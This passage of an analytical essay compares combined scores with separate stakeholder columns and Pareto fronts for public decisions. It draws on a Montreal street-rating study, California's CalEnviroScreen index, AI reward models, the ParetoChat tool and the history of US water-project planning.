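In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) studied how people from different groups judge real streets. They recruited 35 Montreal residents through organisations that serve wheelchair users, older people, recent immigrants and LGBTQIA2+ people (sexual and gender minorities, including Two-Spirit Indigenous people), and interviewed 28 of them about what makes a good public space. Twelve participants rated pictures of 20 sites from 1 to 4 on accessibility, inclusivity, aesthetics and practicality, first alone and then in three discussion groups that negotiated a joint rating. Separately, 17 participants ranked seven pictures on each of 12 criteria.

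The sharpest differences were between disabled participants and the rest. At two sites, including the square Place d'Armes, disabled participants gave the lowest rating on all four criteria, while the averages across the six groups ranged from 2.3 to 3.2. The table shows the accessibility ratings for every site that disabled participants rated 1 or 4.

| Site | Disabled participants | Average of six groups | Rating after discussion |
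|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Rue de la Commune) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 4.0 |
| 16 (Place d'Armes) | 1.0 | 2.32 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 2.52 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 6 (Rue du Boree) | 4.0 | 2.48 | 1.0 |
| 9 (Vivian Avenue) | 4.0 | 2.10 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 4.0 | 2.27 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.48 | 2.6 |

Except for site 19, the places that disabled participants found inaccessible have about the same averages as the places they found fully accessible. A planner using only the average could not tell the two groups of places apart, even though disabled participants have a sixth of the weight, more than wheelchair users have in the street example.

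Other groups disagreed too. LGBTQIA2+ participants often liked lively streets with flags and other signs of welcome, while older participants complained of noise and crowding. Cobbled streets looked attractive but were hard to cross in a wheelchair. The rankings showed these conflicts more clearly than the ratings did, because participants could not rank two pictures equally.

Discussion cleared up factual misunderstandings, such as whether a street had a ramp, but disagreements that came from people's values or experience of a place persisted. A joint rating can hide more than an average does. After discussion, the group rated Rue de la Commune 4 for accessibility, which means "fully accessible for all users", although disabled participants had rated it 1.

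These figures need caution. The joint ratings for Rue de la Commune and Rue du Boree both lie outside the range of the six groups' own ratings. Mushkani and colleagues describe each group as two people, but some of the older women's ratings average 2.7, which is impossible with two whole-number ratings. In the text, they attribute a rating of 1 for the look of Rue du Boree to LGBTQIA2+ participants, but in the table they attribute it to disabled participants. Whatever the exact numbers, a group this small cannot represent Montreal's disabled residents. The researchers also recruited no comparison group from the majority, so the study shows how averages can hide differences among minorities but provides little evidence about how a majority would outvote them.

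Mushkani and colleagues propose to keep disagreement visible by starting with equal weights and repeatedly raising the weight of groups whose ratings are far from the average. This lowers site 18's practicality score from 3.23 to 2.89, which is still close to 3, or "adequately functional", even though disabled participants rated it 1. The method also gives extra weight to a group that is unusually pleased, and it rewards groups that exaggerate.

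### California's environmental-justice index

California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) uses an index called CalEnviroScreen to rank census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. The index combines indicators such as air pollution and poverty into one score for each tract, and a higher score means worse conditions. The state treats the highest-scoring 25 per cent of tracts as disadvantaged communities and reserves a quarter of the proceeds from its carbon market for them.

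Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, reconstructed version 4.0 of the index. It converts each of 21 indicators to a percentile rank, averages the ranks into a score for pollution and a score for the population's vulnerability, and multiplies the two:

score = pollution burden × population characteristics.

A tract with 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for vulnerability gets 39.56 and misses the cut-off, while a tract with 6.5 and 6.1 gets 39.65 and passes. If the state averaged the two scores instead of multiplying them, the first tract would be ahead by 6.75 to 6.30.

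When scores are multiplied instead of added, a high score compensates less for a low one. In the street example, this protects wheelchair users because their low rating drags down A's score. On an index of burdens, it works against the heavily polluted tract, whose extreme pollution cannot make up for its less vulnerable population. A rule that limits compensation therefore protects people with one severe problem only if that problem is recorded as a low score.

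Percentile ranks also hide severity. On a typical indicator, the 80th percentile is 0.6 standard deviations above the 60th, and the 99th is 2.6 above the 80th, but the two steps count almost equally in the index.

Huynh and colleagues varied the scaling, the formula and the health measures, and found that 16.1 per cent of all tracts changed status under at least one combination. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks. They also compared tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, and estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104 per cent, a total of $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts. They published the same estimate in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

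Each choice of measures, formula and weights in a combined score favours some group. The seemingly sensible addition of cancer and kidney disease to the health measures would make low birth weight count for less, and tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation as a result. Measuring lung disease by survey instead of by emergency visits for asthma would help tracts with many immigrants. An insider could increase the number of designated tracts that favour one political party by up to 39 per cent by choosing the formula and weights for that purpose.

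These results show that the ranking is unstable, but they do not show which tracts deserve the money, because nobody has a true measure of total burden to check the ranking against. Any programme with a fixed budget needs a cut-off, and small changes in scoring can always move tracts near it from one side to the other.

The dispute continued in 2026. CalMatters (2026) reported that six San Francisco tracts in Chinatown and the Tenderloin were in the top 25 per cent in the draft of CalEnviroScreen 5.0 but not in the final version in July. Officials attributed the changes to newer data and minor corrections. In its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), OEHHA defends a general statewide tool as transparent, fair and widely applicable.

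The Upstream Evidence Project (2026), which Huynh directs, asked the state to designate tracts by separate indicators as well as by a single score. It asked why a tract with the worst water in the state should miss out on designation because its air is clean. It based its proposal on a federal tool that designates a tract if it passes a threshold for at least one burden and another for low income. Daouda and Gould (2026), in *Encoding Justice with Data*, compared ten American indices and found that six multiply, three add, and only this federal tool uses thresholds.

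Thresholds also have drawbacks. If the state designated every tract in the worst 5 per cent on any of version 5.0's 23 indicators, and the indicators were unrelated, 69 per cent of tracts would qualify. The real share would be lower because burdens overlap, but the money would still be spread across more tracts. Designation by threshold also doesn't guarantee a fair result. Daouda and Gould cite a simulation in which emission cuts aimed at the federally designated tracts sometimes widened racial gaps in exposure to air pollution. *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) raises the related concern that one general definition of vulnerability may misdirect spending on a specific danger such as wildfire.

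In September 2026, California adopted criteria that use both the combined score and the separate pollution score. According to CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026), a tract qualifies if it is in the top 25 per cent overall or in the top 5 per cent for pollution alone. Tracts that overlap sufficiently with those designated in 2022 also qualify, as do tribal lands. The tract with 9.2 for pollution may now qualify on its pollution score, whatever its combined score.

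### Pooled judgements in AI training

Developers of AI language models also combine conflicting evaluations, usually by training a *reward model*, a program that predicts with one number how much people will like an answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, standard training in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, the points method that violates Arrow's independence condition. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed learning a separate reward for each group and training the model for the worst-off one. Mushkani and colleagues also meant the negotiated weights they proposed in 2025 for AI systems. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for training on several objectives still rely mainly on fixed weighted sums or on strict rules for avoiding conflict between objectives.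 The paper's own method lets one objective get worse temporarily if the others gain enough, and it gives the loss less weight as that gain grows. In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness, another language model rated the method's answers 7.49 on average, against 7.13 for the best rival method. These objectives are qualities of an answer, so the test did not measure how the method treats groups of people. If each objective stood for a group, the method would let a majority's gain temporarily override a minority's objection.

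### Protecting a minority with weights

Supporters of a combined score can reply that the problem is the weights, and that the city can raise the wheelchair users' weight above 0.25. At 0.25, each wheelchair user counts three times as much as any other user.

A fixed weight protects wheelchair users unevenly, however. Suppose residents rate A at 10 and shopkeepers rate it at 9, with all the other ratings unchanged. Wheelchair users still lose 5 points, but they now need a weight above 0.42 to stop A. The weight also triples their influence on decisions where they have little at stake, such as the colour of the benches.

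The city could instead protect anyone who faces a severe loss, whichever group they belong to, by giving more points for an improvement from "can barely use the street" to "can use it with help" than for a one-level improvement higher up the scale. Voorhoeve's third step gives the worst-off stronger claims in a similar way, and so do p-means with a low p. All of these methods still produce a combined score, so a combined score does not have to sacrifice minorities. The complaint that it does is right about the plain weighted sum with population weights, which is also the version a city is most likely to regard as neutral.

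### People inside the columns

Separate columns can also hide harm to a minority. The residents' 8 for design A is an average. If a tenth of the residents are blind and rate A at 1 because it has no kerbs to follow with a cane, the column still shows 8 as long as the other residents average just under 9. The city could publish all three columns without anyone noticing the blind residents' low rating.

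Brightline (2026), an advocacy group, objects that California's map gives each tract a single score, which masks the burdens of poor residents who live next to luxury developments. OEHHA, which produces the map, accepts that it cannot show very local conditions. Huynh and colleagues tested part of this objection by using socioeconomic data for smaller areas, which changed the status of only 1.9 per cent of tracts. The choice of formula and health measures mattered far more. But their test still averaged the smaller areas into one score for each tract, so it did not show whether a poor block would qualify by itself.

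In Montreal, two of the participants who differed most from the rest were disabled women from racial minorities, one of them elderly. Separate columns for disabled people, women and older people would each have combined their ratings with those of people with different experiences. Splitting the columns further would soon leave one person in each, which would make the results unreliable and might reveal who gave which rating.

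A city can avoid some of this by publishing, alongside each design's average across groups, how many of the people asked said they could not use the street at all. That count would include the blind residents even if nobody had thought to give them a separate column.

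## Whether decision makers can use an uncombined picture

A separate column for blind residents would show that they rate design A at 1. But each column added to protect a small group gives the council more to read and usually leaves more options on the Pareto front. This hardly matters with four designs, but with a thousand options, hundreds could be on the front, and separate evaluations help only if people can take them in.

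### Why fronts grow

Suppose n options have random scores in d columns, with the columns independent of one another and no ties. Let A(n, d) be the expected number of undominated options. With one column only the top option is undominated, so A(n, 1) = 1. With more columns,

A(n, d) = A(1, d − 1)/1 + A(2, d − 1)/2 + … + A(n, d − 1)/n.

If the options are sorted from best to worst in one column, the k-th option beats every option after it in that column, so only the options before it can dominate it. The k-th option is undominated if it is on the front of the first k options in the other d − 1 columns. That front has A(k, d − 1) members on average, and each of the k options is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance that the k-th option is on it is A(k, d − 1)/k. Adding these chances for all n options gives the formula.

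With two columns and 1,000 options, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. Repeating the calculation gives the other values.

| Columns | Expected undominated options out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |

With four options and three columns, the formula gives 2.9 options on the front, so it is not unusual for a street to have three of its four designs there.

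*Maxima in hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and Hwang, 2005) approximates the expected size of the front for a very long list of options as (ln n)^(d−1) / (d − 1)!, where n is the number of options and d is the number of columns. The number of options matters only through its logarithm, while each added column raises the power of that logarithm by one. With two columns, going from 1,000 options to 100,000 increases the expected front from 7.5 to about 12. Adding a third column to the original 1,000 options increases it to 29. A long list of stakeholders is therefore a bigger problem for a council than a long list of designs.

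Comparing two options at a time leads to the same conclusion. One dominates the other only if it scores better in every column. With d independent columns, the probability of this is 1/2^(d−1), which is a half for two columns, a quarter for three, and 1 in 1,024 for 11, the number of stakeholders in the Bochum energy study. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports how many options were undominated in artificial test problems with 1,024 options each. The share was below 5 per cent with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with 20, so removing the dominated options in that last case would eliminate less than 1 per cent of the total.

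### Conflict between the columns

In practice, groups' scores are seldom independent. The front contains only one option if two groups rank all the options the same way, and all 1,000 if one group's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's.

Between these extremes, conflict changes how fast the front grows. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2009), in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples*, compare two typical random models. With n options and d columns, the front grows like (log n)^(d−1) when the columns are roughly independent, but it can grow like n^(1−1/d) when high scores in one column tend to go with low scores in the others. For two columns, the second rate is the square root of n, so a hundred times as many options makes the front about ten times as long.

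Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, built test problems in which they could set the correlation between objectives, and measured how it changed the share of undominated options. Each problem had 262,144 options, few enough for a computer to check them all. With five objectives and a correlation of −0.2, roughly one option in ten was undominated, or about 26,000. As the correlation rose towards 1, the share fell to around one in 100,000, or two or three options. With two objectives, the share never rose much above one in 10,000. *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also reports fewer undominated options as correlation increases.

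Three or more groups cannot all completely disagree with one another. If residents want the opposite of what shopkeepers want, and shopkeepers want the opposite of what wheelchair users want, then residents and wheelchair users want the same thing. With d groups, the average correlation between their columns cannot be lower than −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 for three groups and −0.25 for five. The three correlations in the street table average about −0.42, so its groups disagree nearly as much as three groups can.

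Advocates of showing the Pareto front recommend it most strongly where stakeholders are in conflict, but conflict also makes the front longer and therefore harder to use. A long front can contain many nearly identical options, though, so its length can exaggerate how many different choices the council has.

### What people do with many objectives

In a laboratory experiment, Kivikangas, Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2025, *Effects of many conflicting objectives on decision-makers’ cognitive burden and decision consistency*) asked participants to make a series of choices between undominated options and varied the number of objectives. They measured cognitive burden through bodily signals, behaviour and self-reports. More objectives increased the burden significantly and made choices less consistent. Participants also adopted strategies that left out some of the objectives.

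This last finding weakens the case for separate columns the most, because an objective that a reader skips has a weight of zero. For example, a busy councillor who reads only two columns of the street table gives the objectives in the other columns no weight.

| Column she skips | Designs still undominated |
|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | A and C |
| Residents | B and C |
| Shopkeepers | A and B |

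If the decision maker skips the wheelchair users' column, A beats B in both remaining columns, and she rejects B even though every group rates it at 6. The city has published every group's ratings, but she has still ignored those of wheelchair users. To ignore them in a formula, someone would have had to write down a weight of zero.

People also change how they see the columns they do read. In *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making*, Carpenter, Yates and colleagues (2016) studied coherence shifting. Before deciding, people gradually come to see the weaknesses of the option they will choose as less severe and less important, and its strengths as more significant, until it seems to dominate the others or nearly so. In three studies that used skin conductance as well as ratings of difficulty, Carpenter and colleagues found that conflict between attributes is unpleasant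 and that this shift helps people cope with it. A councillor leaning towards A may persuade herself that a rating of 1 from wheelchair users is not so bad. She could do something similar with a combined score by adjusting the weights, unless the city had fixed them in advance, but a published table at least lets the wheelchair users point to their rating.

The burden also depends on the task. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review of research on having too many options, reports that people are less likely to feel overloaded by a large set when they are browsing to learn about it than when they have to choose from it. A council could therefore study the front to learn what is possible, then choose from a much shorter list.

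A combined score still requires some of this effort, because somebody has to supply the weights. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* lists the difficulties, including getting priorities from policy makers and communities and managing the group that discusses them. If an analyst asks people to compare criteria in pairs, three criteria need 3 comparisons and ten need 45. Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of trial repetition and problem size on the consistency of decision making*, asked 107 people to rank between 3 and 10 criteria. After the first attempt, they explained the problem of inconsistent answers and gave everyone two more tries. Inconsistency changed significantly with repetition, by an amount that depended on the number of criteria. One careful exercise can produce weights for a whole series of decisions, whereas every reader of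 an uncombined table has to weigh the criteria themselves each time.

### Formulas and unaided judgement

If people skip columns and contradict themselves, a formula might decide better than they do. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since the 1950s. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in only a few. Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even formulas that weight every variable equally often beat expert judgement, as long as someone has picked sensible variables.

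In those studies, though, whether the patient recovered showed who was right. Nothing that happens after the city builds A will show whether it weighed residents against wheelchair users correctly. The evidence applies directly to the forecasts behind the columns, such as the number of accidents on a street without kerbs. For those forecasts, a city should probably trust a tested formula over a councillor's impression.

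Part of the formula's advantage carries over to conflicts of value, because a formula avoids the day-to-day variation in people's answers to the same case. Dawes also discussed formulas that researchers fit to an expert's past judgements, which often predict outcomes better than the expert does because they leave out this variation. A formula fitted to a councillor's past choices could apply her values more steadily than she would. It would also reproduce her habits, so if she had never looked at the wheelchair users' column, the formula would give that column no weight.

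A formula is hard to avoid when the same decision recurs constantly. In *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, Jakob and Blume (2014) accept that computing a Pareto front suits a new problem when a person is available to make the final choice. They doubt that it suits automated planning, where a system repeats nearly the same task, or problems with more than four objectives. Their alternative ranks the objectives by priority and sets a threshold for each one except those with the lowest priority. An objective adds nothing to the weighted sum until every higher-priority objective has passed its threshold.

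Suppose the city puts wheelchair users first, with a threshold of 5, and uses the population weights. Only B passes, so it scores 6.0. The other designs are scored only on the wheelchair users' ratings, so A gets 0.1, C gets 0.4 and D gets 0.5. This rule is simple enough for a council to apply to every street, but a design that wheelchair users rate at exactly 5 gets a very low score, however much everyone else likes it.

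Decision makers can also use both approaches at different stages. Just Eat Takeaway, the delivery company where Ceyhan developed ParetoChat, reassigns orders to couriers on a regular schedule using fixed weights or priorities, because nobody could inspect a front each time. Staff explore the trade-offs on past cases and use what they learn to adjust the settings. Similarly, a city with fifty streets to rebuild could study the separate evaluations for a few of them before agreeing on a rule for the rest.

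### Charts and groups of similar options

For single decisions, the usual remedy is a better display. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) surveyed the available aids. They think that even three or four objectives can make the trade-offs overwhelming, and that five can produce hundreds of options.

One example is the Nile, where Ethiopia's new dam could reduce the water reaching Sudan and Egypt. The countries need a rule for how much water to release from four reservoirs each month for 20 years. The objectives include smaller shortages in Egypt and Sudan and more electricity in Egypt and Ethiopia. Even a simplified version with four objectives produces a cluttered chart when each option is drawn as a line across parallel axes. The analyst can highlight the best option for each objective, but those options may suit nobody else. Plotting the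 objectives two at a time takes 6 charts for four objectives and 55 for eleven, and a reader has to find the same option in each chart.

Dy and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested four kinds of chart: parallel axes, grids of scatter plots, heat maps and radar charts. Participants tried to pick the best option from sets that varied in the number of options and dimensions. Heat maps were quicker to use, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results also suggested a limit on the number of dimensions that people consider, which fits what Kivikangas and colleagues found. If there is such a limit, a better chart will not get people to consider more stakeholders' columns than the limit allows.

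Dy and colleagues had to use ranks and scores to decide which option was best before they could measure accuracy. Their experiment therefore tests whether people can find the option that a particular standard favours. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* describes a similar small experiment, in which people used four displays to look for options of interest among 50 undominated ones. Such tests can rule out a chart that people misread, but they can't establish that a council would reach a fairer decision with a chart it read correctly.

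Another remedy is to show less on the chart. Some methods project many objectives onto a map with two or three dimensions, but this distorts the distances between options, and the axes no longer correspond to individual stakeholders. Others group similar options into clusters, so that the council compares five clusters instead of 500 options. Osika and colleagues point out that options with similar results can have quite different designs, and vice versa. They describe a method that looks for clusters of options that are similar in both results and design.

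Clusters, like averages, can hide a minority. With 11 columns, two options can be close overall even if one stakeholder rates them 1 and 6. If the chart shows only the typical member of each cluster, that stakeholder's objection disappears. The chart should at least give the lowest rating in each column. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with short lists of policies, each the best for some degree of priority to the worst-off, but they use a formula to choose which policies people see.

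Researchers also use decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to find rules that separate preferred options from the rest. These rules may be more useful to a council than any chart because they can be stated in one sentence, such as the finding that every top-ranked energy system in Bochum used the geothermal plant.

### Searching by conversation

Interactive methods show a few options at a time instead of a long list. ParetoChat, Ceyhan's language-model system from October 2026, lets a user ask for a cheaper plan or one between the second and third.

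Ceyhan compared it with the reference point method and NIMBUS, two older interactive methods. The decision maker in these tests was another AI agent, which scored each option it saw with a hidden formula, called a value function, and had to find an option with a high score. The table shows the results for two test problems when that formula was a weighted sum. "Value lost" is how far the final choice fell short of the best option, as a percentage of the gap between the best and the worst on the front.

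| Problem | Method | Options reviewed | Best option found | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objectives | ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 of 30 runs | 4.2% |
| | Reference point | 18.1 | 7 of 30 | 1.6% |
| | NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 of 30 | 6.4% |
| Four objectives | ParetoChat | 5.6 | 5 of 30 | 6.5% |
| | Reference point | 19.5 | 14 of 30 | 1.6% |
| | NIMBUS | 14.8 | 3 of 30 | 6.2% |

The fronts for the three-objective problem had about 4,900 options on average, so getting within about 4 per cent of the best after seeing six is a good result. When Ceyhan told the agent to continue for at least 15 rounds, it reviewed about 11 options, and the loss fell to 1.7 per cent with three objectives and 3.6 per cent with four. When the hidden formula was not a weighted sum, ParetoChat lost more value than either rival on every type of problem.

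Ceyhan reasonably uses the number of options reviewed as a stand-in for mental effort, but an AI agent does not get tired or bored, or start ignoring objectives because there are too many. Other researchers have tested the older interactive methods on people. The ParetoChat simulations show that the search works for a patient user who can score any option immediately, which is roughly what a councillor torn between A and B cannot do.

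Ceyhan's trial on real delivery data showed another weakness. A user working on a case with 449 orders and 284 couriers asked three times to minimise delivery delay. Each time, ParetoChat used a weighted sum that still counted the other objectives, and the delay fell only from 288 minutes to 285. When the user named the method that puts one objective strictly first, ParetoChat applied it, but the resulting plan was dominated by the previous one, with the same delivery delay and travel time to restaurants but 10 minutes of pickup delay instead of 4. The user could spot the misunderstanding because ParetoChat displays its settings. Someone who did not know what a weighted sum was would probably have accepted 288 minutes as the minimum.

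Vague requests are harder to check. When the user asked for a balanced plan, ParetoChat gave all the objectives equal weights. In the street example, equal weights lead to B and population weights lead to A, and a councillor could defend either choice as balanced.

Ceyhan cites Korhonen and Wallenius's observation that people using interactive methods often stop after a few rounds, and that their final choice can depend on where they started. A single user can guard against this by searching again from a different starting point. In a dispute, the starting point becomes something to fight over, because a search that begins at one side's preferred option may well end near it.

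ParetoChat does not yet support decisions by groups. If residents and wheelchair users each used it separately, each group would end up with its own favourite design, and the two groups would still disagree. ParetoChat also does not systematically detect concerns missing from its list of objectives.

### How people react to visible disagreement

Even if a table is readable, seeing disagreement in it may make people trust the decision less. Research on scientific advice gives some reason for concern. In a survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that signs of dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that presenting uncertainty as disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects, while presenting it as error ranges or probabilities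 tended to have positive effects or none.

Those experiments concern experts who disagree about facts, and a reader may reasonably infer from such a disagreement that somebody is wrong or that nobody knows. Hardly anyone would infer that from learning that shopkeepers and wheelchair users want different streets. The findings are more relevant to the advice Stirling recommends, which reports disagreements among scientists. They suggest that a city should label its columns so that readers can tell differences in what people want from differences in what experts predict.

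Officials may react differently from the public. The civil servants who saw Stirling's map of expert views thought it useless, while the minister liked it, but two reactions to one document are weak evidence.

### Testing the two formats against each other

The experiments by Kivikangas and Dy and their colleagues varied the number of objectives or the type of chart, and the Leuven workshop had no comparison group. To compare the formats directly, researchers could give councillors the same decision and randomly assign them to see the combined scores, the separate columns, or both.

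A cautious city would publish the version with both the total and each group's ratings, but councillors might look at the total and stop reading, a risk that neither of the other versions has. Researchers could check for this by asking councillors afterwards which group would lose most from the design they chose. They could also change one group's ratings and see whether anyone's choice changed, which would reveal the columns that people had ignored.

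Researchers could test whether councillors make the same choice a month later, and whether they stand by it after someone from the losing group explains how it would affect them. Accuracy would be the wrong measure, for the same reason that the studies of expert prediction do not settle the question. Researchers would also have to vary the number of columns. Most councillors could read all three columns for a street with three groups, so a test there would favour separate columns, and its result might not hold for a decision with eleven.

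## Who sets the priorities when the analyst does not

A councillor who decides to build A after reading three separate columns has still weighed residents against wheelchair users. Supporters of combined scores argue that anyone who picks from a Pareto front assigns weights anyway and might as well write them down. This argument has a mathematical basis, but the mathematics doesn't fully support their conclusion.

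### The weights behind a choice

The mathematics is simplest when the possible scores form a *convex set*, meaning that if the council can achieve two combinations of scores, it can also achieve every combination on the straight line between them. For example, suppose two groups share a budget, and the council can give them any pair of scores (a, b) for which a² + b² is at most 100. The Pareto front is a quarter of a circle from (10, 0) to (0, 10).

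Take any point on this front. The points that would be better for both groups fill a corner above and to the right of it, and the council can achieve none of them. Because the achievable set has no dents, a straight line can pass between it and that corner, touching the set at the chosen point. The slope of the line gives the weights. Every achievable point lies on the line or on the near side of it, so for the chosen point x

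w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every achievable y,

with no weight below zero. The chosen point therefore has the highest weighted sum under those weights. A council that picks (6, 8) acts as if the first group had a weight of 0.43 and the second 0.57.

When there are only a few options, many sets of weights can put the same option first, so a choice reveals only a range of possible weights. The limits of that range for the street are as follows.

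| Design built | What the choice implies, if the council uses a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| A | Residents weigh at least 0.33 and wheelchair users at most 0.29 |
| B | Wheelchair users weigh at least 0.23 and shopkeepers at most 0.40 |
| C | Shopkeepers weigh at least 0.40 and residents at most 0.37 |

Further decisions narrow the range of possible weights and can expose an inconsistency. Suppose the council builds A here, but on the next street it rejects a design rated 9, 8 and 1 in favour of one that every group rates 6. No weights fit both decisions, because the rejected design offered residents and shopkeepers more than A did, for the same loss to wheelchair users. An association of wheelchair users could fairly ask why their loss ruled out one design and not the other.

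### A choice that no weights explain

The earlier example of three plans scored (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) is an exception. Neither of the other plans dominates the third, but no weights give it the highest weighted score, so choosing it does not reveal a person's weights.

This can happen because the three plans do not form a convex set. The point (5, 5) lies on the line between the first two plans but is not on the list. If the council could alternate between those two plans from year to year, each group would average 5, and (4, 4) would be dominated. If the plans are for a building that will stand for fifty years, the council cannot alternate, and (4, 4) is a reasonable choice for anyone who refuses to leave a group with nothing. It also has the highest equally weighted p-mean for any p below about 0.76. Choosing it still expresses a priority about how much one group's gain can make up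 for another's loss.

The argument proves that a decision-maker who chooses an option has set a priority, but not that she should have set it before seeing the options, or that an analyst should have set it for her. She may have learned what she was willing to give up only by looking at what was possible.

The weights implied by a vote may not describe anyone's view. Because majority preference among A, B and C is circular, the winner depends on the order of the votes. With no change in the councillors' values, the implied weight for shopkeepers would be below 0.4 if B won and above 0.4 if C won.

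### The dispute over American water projects

American economists argued for years about who should set such priorities in planning dams and flood defences. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the federal government to take part in a scheme only if the scheme's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded its costs. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* quotes this test, which adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses.

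Agencies applied the test inconsistently, and in 1950 a committee of officials issued a handbook to standardise it. The handbook's economists measured benefits as additions to national income, which left them unsure how to treat outdoor recreation (Banzhaf 2023, *Distribution and Disputation*). In 1948 the National Park Service had simply declared that the benefits of recreation equalled the cost of the facilities built for it.

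That rule lowered a project's *benefit-cost ratio*, its benefits divided by its costs. Suppose a dam has benefits of 150 and costs of 100, a ratio of 1.5. Adding recreation facilities with costs and benefits of 50 each lowers the ratio to 1.33. The Bureau of Reclamation, which wanted the dams, was furious, and the Park Service switched to assuming that benefits were twice the costs, which would make the ratio in this example 1.67. The Park Service's director, Newton Drury, had turned against a dam planned on its land at Echo Park, near the Colorado-Utah border. Banzhaf finds it plausible that Drury chose the second rule because he knew the economists would reject it.

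In 1962 a group at Harvard proposed a different approach. The Harvard Water Program, which included the political scientist Arthur Maass and the economist Robert Dorfman, wanted analysts to report national income, environmental quality, regional development and inequality separately. Maass's procedure had four steps:

1. Agency analysts show how much of one objective each project or design gives up for another.
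2. The executive proposes a programme to Congress.
3. Congress decides.
4. The analysts use that decision to design better alternatives for the next round.

Analysts would in effect draw the Pareto front and leave the choice to elected politicians. According to Banzhaf, Dorfman later wrote that only democratic decisions can settle questions of social value, so the answers cannot be used as data in making those decisions.

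Robert Haveman and Myrick Freeman, economists at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, wanted to combine the objectives into a single function. They distrusted Congress because members used water projects to bring money to their districts. Both had tried weighting benefits according to who received them. Haveman took his weights from marginal tax rates, which he treated as evidence of how Congress valued income for rich and poor. With these weights, more of the Army Corps of Engineers' projects passed the benefit-cost test than without them. Freeman chose his own weights, and most of the Bureau of Reclamation's projects still failed.

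Each side said the other's method invited manipulation. Freeman, Haveman and their colleague Jack Knetsch argued that using several objectives, some without prices, would let officials justify almost anything. Maass's group replied that a single measure encourages officials to adjust the numbers whenever Congress cares about something the measure omits. The Park Service episode supports both arguments. Officials did fight over an unpriced concern by changing the figure for it in a single ratio, but they could do so only because nobody had a reliable way to value recreation.

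Freeman and his colleagues had a stronger objection to taking weights from Congress's decisions: the method is circular. If the city infers from its decision to build A that wheelchair users get a weight of at most 0.29, and applies that limit to the next street, it will approve whatever resembles its last decision. Analysts could then criticise only projects that were dominated. Haveman's tax rates avoid the narrowest version of this circularity because they come from a different kind of decision, but Banzhaf points out that existing policies are not necessarily ethical. This objection applies to using implied weights as a standard for future decisions, but they can still be used to show a council what it has done.

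An earlier history, *Objective or Multi-Objective?* (Banzhaf 2009), presents the debate as an example of how badly social scientists in one small field can misunderstand one another. But the two sides also wanted different things from an analyst. The Resources for the Future economists wanted one who could tell Congress it was wrong, while the Harvard group wanted one who could show Congress its choices.

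### Separate accounts and a single objective

For a time, Maass's reform seemed likely to succeed. The Water Resources Council, a federal body that coordinated the water agencies, began revising the planning rules in 1969. The rules adopted in 1973 set two objectives, national economic development and environmental quality. They had planners record effects in four accounts: one for each objective, one for regional development and one for social well-being.

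In 1983 the Reagan administration replaced the earlier planning rules with guidelines that kept four accounts but required only the one for national economic development. Planners had to recommend the alternative with the greatest net economic benefit consistent with protecting the environment, unless the head of the department granted an exception. They could still fill in the other accounts, but those no longer had equal standing in the choice.

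Congress later ordered another revision. The federal government issued new principles in 2013 and guidelines in 2014, and in 2020 Congress told the Army to write the procedures for applying them. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) published the procedures in December 2024, and they took effect the following month. They were still in the Code of Federal Regulations, as *33 CFR Part 234*, in August 2026.

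According to the U.S. Army's *Procedures to evaluate water resource investments*, which introduced the proposed version, the aim is to maximise net public benefits, including economic, environmental and social ones. This is broader than the 1983 objective but not quite what Maass wanted. To maximise a net total, a planner has to decide how much wetland makes up for a dollar of flood damage. If the planner decides this before Congress sees the alternatives, an analyst is again setting the priority.

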